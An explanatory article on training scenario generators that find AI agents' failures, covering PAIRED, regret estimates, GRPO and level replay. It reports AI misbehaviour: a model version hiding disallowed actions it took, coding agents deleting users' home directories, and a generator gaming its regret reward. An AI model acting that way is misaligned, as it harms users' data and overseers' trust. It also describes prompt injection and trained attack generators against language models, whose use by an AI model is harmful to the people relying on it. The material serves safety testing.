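# Training generators of scenarios that make AI agents fail

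## What is a learned scenario generator, and why train one?

A learned scenario generator is a machine-learning model trained to produce situations that another AI system handles badly. A scenario might be the layout of a maze, the movements of other cars on a simulated road, or a user's request along with the files and web pages that an assistant will come across while carrying it out. Researchers train these generators to find failures that they can study and train the system to avoid, because a capable system's worst failures are often too rare to turn up by chance.

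The work grew out of research on simulated worlds and safety testing of language models. In simulated worlds, the algorithm PAIRED (2020) trained a generator of mazes and similar tasks. The work on language models includes GPT-Red, a generator that OpenAI trained at production scale. Papers call the generator an adversary, teacher, attacker, red-teamer or investigator. They call the target agent, the system whose failures the generator looks for, a student, protagonist or defender.

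### Reinforcement learning in brief

Both models usually learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and learning from the scores they receive. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. For an agent built on a language model, an action is text, either an answer or a command to a tool such as a browser or a file manager. The agent's policy is the rule that turns everything the agent has seen so far into a probability for each possible next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) equates the policy of such an agent with the model's internal parameters, so "updating the policy" means changing the model's weights.

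An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. The agent collects rewards, which are numerical scores for what it does, and their sum over the episode is the return. Many systems give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step that has passed, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Training makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. It maximises the average return over the scenarios included in training.

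### Why rare failures escape ordinary training

If an agent has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something disastrous in each episode, the chance of at least one disaster in n episodes is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

| Episodes run | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

So a training run of 10,000 episodes has about a one in ten chance of containing the failure. Even when it does, the failure barely affects the average return, because a single bad episode would have to lose a hundred times what a normal episode gains to lower that average by about one percent.

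In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind met this problem with simulated humanoids trained to stay standing. The median agent fell once per 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's whole training had used. Language models can fail at similarly low rates. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in under 0.001% of internal-testing interactions, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then hid what they had done.

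Failures too rare to appear in testing can happen every day in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. An agent that fails once per 100,000 episodes will fail ten times a day, on average, if it runs a million episodes a day.

Training a generator is worthwhile only if some scenarios are more likely to cause failures than others. Jones and colleagues estimated each query's failure probability from many sampled answers and found that the risk was often concentrated in the queries where that probability was highest. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 makes the agent fail 10% of the time and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is only one in 100,000, but a generator that has learned to produce the dangerous scenario causes a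 failure about once every ten episodes.

### The loop

Every system of this kind repeats the same cycle. The generator proposes scenarios, and a validity check removes those that are impossible, irrelevant or rigged. The target agent acts in the remaining scenarios, and a judge, which may be a program or another language model, decides whether each episode counts as a failure. Training then uses the verdicts to update the generator, the target agent or both.

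Agents that work on people's files are a good example because the failure is easy to picture and has happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that coding agents, which have reached millions of users, read and write files on the user's own machine. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained how GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. With full access to the machine and no sandbox, the model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, then mistakenly deleted the home directory. According to The Decoder, OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare. One may be *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, in which the investor Matt Shumer reported losing most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task.

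Suppose a developer trains a generator to look for this sort of accident before releasing an agent. The generator proposes five scenarios, each a small simulated file system with a user who asks the agent to free up disk space. In one, the user tells the agent to delete everything, including photographs. The validity check discards that scenario because obeying would not be a mistake. The agent tries each of the other four eight times, because its behaviour varies from run to run. The judge, here a short program, compares the files before and after each attempt. In two scenarios with clearly labelled junk folders, the agent never errs. In the third, where a folder labelled as temporary also holds the user's current work, it deletes the wrong files in two of the eight attempts. In the fourth, where a setting for the temporary folder points to the user's documents, it deletes the wrong files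 in six of the eight.

The generator's update makes scenarios like the fourth more likely. If the developer is also training the agent, the agent's update favours the attempts in which it looked at the folder's contents before deleting anything.

Training with a judge that checked only for wrong deletions would soon produce an agent that never deletes anything. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which implements the full loop for tool-using agents, therefore uses a language model to score each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for whether the agent met the legitimate part of the request. The target agent's reward is the sum of the two scores. The generator writes the user's request, the tool definitions and the results that the tools return, and its reward is the negative of the agent's average reward over several attempts. An untrained model did not reliably write valid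 tasks of this kind, so Wang and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate about 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial and half benign.

The validity check plays a similar role for the generator. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that generated experience helps only while the tasks stay diverse, solvable and relevant, and a reward for failure does not by itself ensure any of these.

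### From scores to updates

Most of the recent language-model systems turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, about as large as the one that is learning, to predict what score to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and grades each against the others:

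advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes the text of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap limits how much any single update can change.

In the third file scenario, an attempt scores 1 if the agent deleted the right files and 0 if it did not. Six ones and two zeros have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failed one gets −1.73. For the generator, the group consists of the four scenarios, and the reward of each is the share of attempts that failed: 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The third scenario exposed a real fault, but its advantage is 0 because its reward equals the group mean.

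When all attempts in a group score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Wang and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case, as does *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of generators that write attacks on language models. The agent therefore learns nothing from a scenario that it always fails or never fails. For rare failures, this is a worse obstacle than the averaging described earlier. If the agent fails once per 100,000 attempts, only about one in 12,500 groups of eight contains a failure. If it fails a quarter of the time, about 90% of groups contain both outcomes.

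The other common tool is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training with the penalty maximises

reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of π from the start of training. The KL term is the average, over texts that π writes, of log(π(text) ÷ π_ref(text)). It is zero while the two models agree and grows as π comes to favour texts that the reference model would hardly ever have written. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the penalty on language models, gives several reasons for it: the penalty keeps outputs varied and coherent, and it keeps the model within the range where the learned reward can be trusted.

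A generator needs all of that, because it could otherwise score easily by writing gibberish that happens to confuse the judge. But the penalty is largest for exploits that the starting model was least likely to write, and some of those may be the rare finds the developer wants. The coefficient β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. Developers choose it by trial, and DeepSeekMath used 0.04.

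### What training adds over cheaper methods

Random sampling needs no generator, and it measures how often the agent fails in normal use. A generator's attack success rate (ASR), the share of its attempts that make the agent fail as intended, doesn't measure this, because the generator picks scenarios for their difficulty. But random sampling can take many more episodes to find a failure. Uesato and colleagues compared it with a failure predictor trained on records of earlier, less capable versions of the same agent. The predictor ranked randomly drawn starting conditions rather than writing scenarios, and the researchers ran the agent only on the one ranked most likely to cause a failure. This found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random sampling in simulated driving, and with 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid (a median of 33 against 110,000). It worked because the early agents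 failed in ways related to the final agent's failures, which may not be true in other settings.

Hand-written tests are repeatable and allow fair comparison between models, but they stay fixed while the agent changes. In the humanoid experiments, for example, the researchers also reran every starting position that had made the agent fall during training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one agent, which had learned to handle those positions and still fell from others.

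The closest alternative to training a generator is prompting a capable language model to write difficult scenarios. To test what training adds, Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same 14-billion-parameter model write single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 before and after reinforcement learning, using the same instructions. On held-out harmful requests, the success rate rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. When the generator could hold a conversation of up to five turns, the gain was smaller, from 59.1% to 90.0%.

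Greater willingness to write attacks does not by itself explain the 14-billion-parameter model's improvement. A version with its refusals already removed scored 22.5% and 52.5%, slightly worse than the ordinary prompted model. Willingness was clearly part of the improvement for one reasoning model in the study, which scored zero before training. The trained generator's results against GPT-4.1 could overstate its skill, since GPT-4.1 was also its target during training. But most of the skill carried over to three models not used in its training, against which its single-message attacks succeeded 69% to 78% of the time.

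A generator can still adapt its scenarios when its weights are frozen. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a frozen GPT-5.4 designs the tasks and plays the attacker. It keeps a record of attack patterns that worked and uses it to refine the tasks. Only the target agent is trained with reinforcement learning. Such a generator can adapt only as far as its record and existing abilities allow.

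### Finding failures and training on them

A developer can use a generator to search for an agent's failures or to train the agent on them. For search, the generator trains against a fixed target agent and produces a list of failures for people to examine. For training, the developer can train the agent against a finished generator or co-train the two, updating both models against each other in the same run. A search succeeds if it finds one serious failure, but training needs many different failures, at a difficulty the agent can learn from. Otherwise the agent will learn to avoid one failure and still make the others.

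Scenarios also differ in whether they are hostile, meaning that someone in them is trying to misuse or hijack the agent. Much of the work on hostile scenarios concerns prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. A direct injection is placed in the user's message to override the developer's rules, while an indirect one is placed in something the agent reads during its task, such as a web page or the output of a tool. In the file example, an indirect injection might be a document in the folder that contains an instruction to erase another document. Wang and colleagues train on both forms, along with tampered tool descriptions, misinformation and plainly harmful requests.

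The accidents with GPT-5.6 involved no attacker. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had warned in the system card that the model could assume actions were permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited them. An ambiguous request is enough to make such an agent do damage, and a generator trained only on attacks may never write such requests.

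OpenAI had already trained an earlier model on a hazard of this ordinary kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they worked. OpenAI therefore used a "user model" during reinforcement learning to make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving them in place. The card describes no training of the user model, so this was practice on a known hazard rather than a search for new ones. On OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76, compared with 0.75 for its predecessor.

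## Why reward the generator for regret rather than for failure?

Rewarding a generator of new hazards for the target agent's low score, as AgentSafeEvo does, can lead it to set tasks that no agent could do, because those are the surest way to make an agent fail. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) rewarded a maze generator for an agent's low scores, and the generator built mazes with goals that the agent could not reach.

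*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem in driving. The generator can choose a severe snowstorm and a starting speed at which any car loses its grip. Every driving policy then has the same worst case, so training for the worst case doesn't favor any policy over another. An agent trained only in such storms also doesn't learn to drive in good weather.

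Impossible tasks can also teach an agent to give up. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, the robot can't see which cabinet holds the bowl, and it is penalized for a failed attempt. In real use the bowl would never be in the locked cabinet, so the robot should always try. But a generator rewarded for the robot's low scores will put the bowl in the locked cabinet, and against that generator the robot does better by sometimes not trying.

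Dennis and colleagues proposed regret as the reward instead. Regret is the best return any agent could get in a scenario, minus the return the target agent gets. A maze with no route to the goal has zero regret because no agent could do better, and so does a maze that the target agent already solves as well as possible. The generator therefore gets a reward only for scenarios in which the target agent does worse than it could.

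### Three ways to fill in an environment

The method starts from an underspecified environment, which is a simulation that leaves some of its settings open. The usual mathematical model of a task, the partially observable Markov decision process, lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, what the agent observes, the rewards, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. An underspecified environment adds a set Θ of free parameters, and the transition function depends on them as well:

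T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. Choosing a value θ from Θ turns the underspecified environment into one scenario. In a maze, θ might be the positions of the walls. In a robot simulation, it might be a force on each joint, with a new value at every time step. The developer has to specify what can vary but not how often each value should occur, which is usually harder to know.

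Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the problem of choosing θ automatically to suit the agent's current training. Write U(π, θ) for the average return of policy π in scenario θ. Then

regret(π, θ) = maximum over all policies π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Dennis and colleagues compare three ways of choosing θ. Each corresponds to an existing rule from decision theory for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

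| Method | Scenarios it trains π on | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Uniformly random ones, whatever π is | Insufficient reason (Laplace): treat all possibilities as equally likely and choose the best average |
| Minimax training | Those where U(π, θ) is lowest | Maximin (Wald): choose the best worst case |
| Minimax regret | Those where regret(π, θ) is highest | Minimax regret (Savage): choose the smallest worst-case regret |

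Beyond these three, Dennis and colleagues prove that in finite environments almost any sensible ranking of policies matches some way of choosing scenarios. The main requirement is that the ranking never favours one policy over another if the first policy's best outcome is worse than the second's worst.

Two small examples from the paper show how the other rules go wrong. In both, a return of 75 or more is a success and a return of 0 or less is a failure. In one, a timid policy gets 0 in each of two scenarios, while a bold policy gets 100 in the first scenario and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. Maximin chooses the timid policy because its worst case is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret chooses the bold policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the timid policy.

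The other example has five scenarios. A steady policy scores 75 in all of them. Five specialists each score 100 in four scenarios and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each specialist. Each specialist averages 80 across the scenarios, so domain randomization favours a specialist over the steady policy, even though the specialist fails completely in one scenario out of five. Reweighting the scenarios doesn't help, because under any weighting at least one specialist averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100. The steady policy is also the better choice for anyone worried about rare failures.

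### How PAIRED works

In most environments the best achievable return is unknown, so regret can't be computed exactly. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it by training a second agent for comparison. It trains three models: the generator, the target agent (the protagonist), and the antagonist, which has the same design as the target agent but is allied with the generator. Each round has four steps.

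1. The generator chooses θ, which fixes one scenario.
2. The target agent and the antagonist each attempt that scenario, separately.
3. The program estimates the regret as U(antagonist, θ) − U(target agent, θ).
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three models, with the regret as the reward for the generator and the antagonist and its negative as the reward for the target agent.

Dennis and colleagues also tried training the two agents on the environment's ordinary reward in the last step, while the generator still learned from regret. Agents trained this way solved longer mazes, probably because the other agent's varying score makes regret a noisy signal.

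A single attempt by each agent gives a poor estimate. In practice both agents make several attempts at the same scenario, and the program subtracts the target agent's average from the antagonist's best:

regret ≈ best antagonist return − average target-agent return

Suppose the antagonist scores 0, 0.8 and 0.2 in three attempts, and the target agent scores 0.3, 0 and 0. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the target agent's average, or 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. One good attempt by the antagonist is enough to show that the scenario is solvable, but using its best score biases the estimate upward. If both agents solve a maze half the time and get one point for each success, the estimate will usually be about 0.5, even though neither agent is better. Later methods estimate regret in other ways, some without an antagonist.

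Now suppose that the generator can choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Target agent's return | Generator's reward under minimax | Generator's reward under regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Minimax picks maze B, where the target agent does worst. If the goal there can't be reached, the agent gets the same score whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Regret picks maze C, which the antagonist has shown to be solvable and where the target agent could improve a lot.

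Rewarding regret also steers the generator toward the easiest tasks that the target agent can't yet solve. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and an agent that never reaches it earns nothing. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 for a maze it finishes in 25 steps and 0.55 for one it finishes in 125. If the target agent fails both, the shorter maze has the higher regret. Once the target agent learns to solve that maze, the regret disappears and the generator has to produce something harder, so the tasks form a curriculum without anyone designing it.

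This makes regret a good objective for training the agent, but a less direct one for finding worst cases. Lanier and colleagues point out that maximising regret selects the tasks in which better behaviour would raise the return most, which need not be the hardest tasks that are still possible. If the best possible return in a scenario is 0.3 and the target agent gets 0, the regret is 0.3. If the best possible return in another is 0.9 and the agent gets 0.4, the regret is 0.5, so the generator gets more reward for the second scenario even though the agent fails completely in the first. A developer who wants the generator to find severe failures has to make sure that they greatly reduce the agent's reward.

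### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove two main results, one about what a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret can do and one about when PAIRED would find such a policy.

Any policy that minimises worst-case regret succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, at least one policy must succeed in all those scenarios. Second, the returns from successes must all fall within one band and the returns from failures within a lower band, with a gap between the bands wider than either band.

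A policy that succeeds in every solvable scenario falls short of the best return by at most the width of the success band in solvable scenarios and the width of the failure band in unsolvable ones. Both widths are smaller than the gap, C, so its regret is always below C. A policy that minimises worst-case regret must therefore also keep its regret below C. Failing a solvable scenario means a regret of at least C, so such a policy never fails one.

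The reward that Dennis and colleagues used in their maze experiments doesn't meet the theorem's condition on the bands. Success earns from 0.1 to almost 1 and failure earns 0, so the success band is about 0.9 wide and the gap between the bands is only 0.1. Under that reward, a slow success can have higher regret than a failure. An agent that takes 200 steps to finish the 25-step maze has a regret of 0.63, while one that never finishes the 125-step maze has a regret of 0.55. A judge that gives one fixed score for success and another for failure always meets the condition.

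The theorem also needs a single policy that can succeed everywhere. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give an example where no such policy exists. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. It can do no better than guess, so its regret is 1 in each maze. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where the agent could still improve but its regret is never more than 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore keeps producing the two T-mazes, each half the time, after the agent has nothing left to learn from them, and never produces the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the scenarios already covered, then repeating the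 game over the rest. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, their algorithm did significantly better than standard regret-based training.

The theorem about PAIRED itself concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Suppose PAIRED reaches one, and the generator and the antagonist are also a joint best response to the target agent, meaning that they couldn't raise the regret even by changing together. Then the target agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove this by treating the generator and the antagonist as a single player. That player tries to maximise the same regret that the target agent tries to minimise, so the game is zero-sum and the result follows from the standard minimax theorem.

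*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) combines the two theorems to guarantee that, at equilibrium and under the reward conditions, the target agent can solve every solvable scenario. But Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that real training may never reach an equilibrium. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found a clear case of this in simulated car racing. Early in training, the generator found tracks that the antagonist handled much better than the target agent did. The target agent never caught up, so the generator could earn regret from very simple tracks. After 5 million steps, the target agent still couldn't drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both had learned from the same tracks with the same algorithm.

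Without the joint best response, there is still a weaker guarantee that, at any equilibrium, the target agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario. Otherwise the generator would have chosen a scenario where the antagonist was ahead, and the target agent could have gained by copying the antagonist. This guarantee is more useful when the antagonist is better. Dennis and colleagues also tried versions that gave the generator no permanent partner, because the antagonist in each scenario was whichever agent performed best. Agents trained this way solved simpler mazes and did worse on new mazes than agents trained with the original version.

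The generator can also cooperate too much with the antagonist. Comparing the two agents is fair only if both face the same scenario, and a generator that can react during an episode may treat them differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to apply PAIRED to a simulated robot whose joint resistance the generator could change as the robot moved. The generator appeared to tell the two agents apart. It made the task easier for the antagonist and noticeably harder for the target agent, which raised the measured regret without finding a real weakness. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart, but the robot's position alone may have been enough once the two agents had begun to move differently.

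### The maze and hopper experiments

For their main experiments, Dennis and colleagues used a square grid with 169 free tiles. The generator placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks one at a time. It could see the whole maze as it built, while the agents could see only a five-by-five patch of tiles. For the minimax comparison, the researchers removed the antagonist and rewarded the generator when the target agent's returns were low. For domain randomization, they placed everything at random.

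They then tested the trained agents on layouts not used in training, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. All the methods handled the simple layouts fairly well, but the minimax agents were significantly worse on one with 50 scattered blocks. The differences were much larger on the hardest layouts, which a person had designed. In Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, minimax agents in 10% and randomly trained agents in none. In Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. PAIRED was also the only method whose mazes had routes to the goal that grew steadily longer during training.

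*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) reports that PAIRED had outperformed random sampling in a comparison that gave PAIRED 50 blocks and random sampling only 25. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse, because random mazes of that density are already complicated enough to train a capable agent. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 25 blocks for every method.

| Test | Random sampling | Minimax | PAIRED |
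|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, 2020 (attempts solved) | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze, 2020 (attempts solved) | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Labyrinth, 2021 (average return) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Maze, 2021 (average return) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Eight test mazes, 2021 (average return) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The 2021 agents trained for 250 million steps, compared with 3 billion for the original PAIRED agents, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In the 2021 results, PAIRED did better than minimax but worse than random sampling overall. It trailed random sampling by more in car racing, where the target agent had fallen behind. On 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, PAIRED agents scored 19 on average, while agents trained on randomly sampled tracks scored 341.

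These results count against PAIRED's trained generator more than against regret. The same study tested a method without a trained generator, which samples mazes at random, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on them. This method averaged 0.6 on the eight test mazes, better than PAIRED or plain random sampling. Selecting mazes by regret therefore helped. Learning to build high-regret mazes from scratch was hard because the generator had to place dozens of objects before it received any reward, and the two agents that determined the reward kept changing.

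Mediratta and colleagues later made the generator competitive by adding a bonus that keeps the generator and both agents from settling too early on a narrow range of choices, and by training the target agent to imitate the antagonist. With 25 blocks, these changes raised the share of attempts solved from 0.27 to 0.77 in Labyrinth and from 0.0 to 0.26 in Maze. Across 12 test mazes, the average rose from 0.24 to 0.59, close to the 0.64 that regret-based selection of random mazes achieved.

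Dennis and colleagues compared regret with minimax on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The generator applied extra torque to each of the robot's joints at every time step. To keep the minimax generator from overwhelming the robot early on, they limited the generator to a tenth of the robot's own strength at first and raised the limit to full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached full strength, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED generator, under the same limit, continued to set tasks that the robot could manage. The PAIRED agents also coped better when the robot's mass and the friction of the ground were changed. The generator could see only the time step, and the program applied the same torques to both agents, which ruled out the unequal treatment that Dharna and colleagues describe.

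### Hazards that neither agent can handle

PAIRED gives maze B in the earlier example zero regret whether its goal is walled in or is reachable but neither agent has yet learned to get there, because its only evidence that a maze is solvable is the antagonist's success. If a skilled agent could earn 0.8 in maze B, the maze's true regret would be 0.8, higher than maze C's 0.7, and a generator rewarded for true regret would choose it.

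Training may never correct this. The generator gains nothing by offering maze B while the antagonist fails it, and the antagonist can't learn to solve a maze that the generator doesn't offer. Since neither can gain by changing alone, this can be a stable equilibrium. The two could raise the regret by changing together, so the condition of a joint best response excludes this equilibrium, but PAIRED updates them separately and doesn't enforce the condition. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which builds on PAIRED, notes that the generator can no longer train the target agent if the antagonist stops improving.

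Something similar can happen at the start of training. When Dennis and colleagues had the generator fill the grid tile by tile, their agents learned to solve mazes with routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual controls. They think this is probably because an untrained generator working tile by tile mostly builds impossible mazes, so both agents fail and the generator has no regret to learn from.

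The same weakness appears in safety tasks. So and colleagues compared PAIRED with several other methods on simulated tasks where the agent must avoid unsafe states, such as a collision or a fall. They found that in hard but survivable settings, both PAIRED agents tended to fail at first, so the estimated regret was zero and the antagonist had nothing to learn from. In one such setting, a car had to overtake through a narrow gap, in conditions that random sampling rarely produced.

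Their own method records every setting that the agent has survived at least once and trains a classifier to predict which others are survivable. It then draws 88% of its training scenarios from settings that the classifier does not yet mark as survivable, so the agent keeps training on hazards it always fails. On the challenging settings, coverage was over 50% higher than with the best earlier method. But the method assumes a deterministic simulation, in which one safe run proves that a setting is survivable. If the agent behaves differently from run to run, it may have survived by luck.

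Lanier and colleagues penalise the generator for any scenario in which even an agent trained specially for that scenario can't reach a minimum return. This rules out impossible tasks while keeping the search for worst cases. However, So and colleagues point out that the special training takes a lot of computation and may fail on a very hard scenario. The method would then penalise the generator for a hazard that an agent could have learned to handle.

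The blind spot could be serious for language-model agents, because a target agent and an antagonist that are copies of the same model may well share the fault the developer is looking for. In the file example, both might delete the user's documents, and the regret would be zero. A reward for failure would catch this case, provided something else guarantees that the task is possible. The file scenarios nearly have this guarantee, because an agent can always look inside a folder before deleting it. Regret is more useful in physical simulations like the hopper, where the developer often can't tell a hard scenario from an impossible one.

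## How is regret estimated when the best possible score is unknown?

Computing a scenario's true regret requires the best possible policy for that scenario, which is available only in very simple tasks. PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for that policy. Most later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the target agent's own attempts. This takes less compute, but those attempts can't show what a better agent would have done.

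### Three substitutes

Two common estimates rely on a value function, a network that many reinforcement-learning methods train alongside the policy. Its output V(oₜ) is a prediction of the return the agent will collect from step t onward, given what it has observed. After each step, the program compares that prediction with what happened next:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

A positive δₜ means the step went better than predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) sums these surprises from each step to the end of the episode, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages the results over the episode's T steps:

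PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much less the later surprises count.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the best possible return with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the scenario, and subtracts the return the value function currently predicts:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

Suppose the agent once earned 0.8 in a maze and the value function now predicts 0.3 throughout. MaxMC is then 0.5, which is a sensible estimate of regret if the agent usually earns about 0.3. But if the agent has since mastered the maze and the value function is wrong, MaxMC is still 0.5 while the true regret is close to zero. If the agent has never solved the maze, R_max is 0 and the prediction is probably near 0, so MaxMC is also near 0 even if a better agent could solve the maze.

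PVL also tends to be low in mazes that the agent never solves, because it counts only outcomes that are better than predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that this is odd for an estimate of regret, which should be high where the agent does badly.

The third substitute needs no value function. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a scenario, the scenario's learnability is p(1 − p). Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, justify the formula by interpreting p as how often the agent has a success to learn from and 1 − p as how much it could still improve. Learnability is 0 at a success rate of 0, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9.

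The table compares learnability with true regret, assuming that a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and a perfect agent would always succeed.

| Success rate | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the file example, the agent deleted the wrong files in two of eight attempts at one scenario and in six of eight at another. The second scenario has three times the regret of the first but the same learnability. Learnability is therefore better for finding scenarios the agent can practise on than for finding those where it is most dangerous. Learnability is also the variance of a pass-or-fail score, so its square root is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Both are zero when all attempts pass or all fail.

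### Replaying and editing scenarios

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) uses a score of this kind to choose among randomly generated scenarios, or "levels". Its robust version, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, is the method that beat both PAIRED and plain random sampling in the 2021 maze comparison. It keeps a buffer, a stored collection of high-scoring scenarios, and in each round it does one of two things, chosen at random:

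1. It draws a new random scenario, runs the agent there without updating it, and computes the score. If the score is high enough, the scenario goes into the buffer, replacing a low-scoring one if the buffer is full.
2. It draws a scenario from the buffer, trains the agent on it, and updates its score.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying scenario i as

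P(i) = (1 − τ) × rank(i)^(−1/β) ÷ Σⱼ rank(j)^(−1/β) + τ × staleness(i) ÷ Σⱼ staleness(j)

Rank 1 is the highest score, and staleness measures how long ago the agent last trained on the scenario. With three scenarios in the buffer and β = 1, the first term alone would give them probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. Lowering β to 0.3 changes these to 89%, 9% and 2%. The second term makes scenarios more likely to be chosen if the agent hasn't trained on them recently, since their scores may be out of date because the agent has changed.

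The original PLR also trained the agent on the new random scenarios. Robust PLR discards the experience from them, yet its agents do better in unfamiliar environments. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) calls this counterintuitive and suggests it happens because the agent then learns only from scenarios selected for high regret.

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, 2022) adds a step that makes a few random changes to scenarios from the buffer, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the agent on each edited version and keeps the versions that score well. A maze one wall away from a useful maze is more likely to be useful than a random one, so difficulty can build up over many edits without a trained generator.

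### What the estimates actually track

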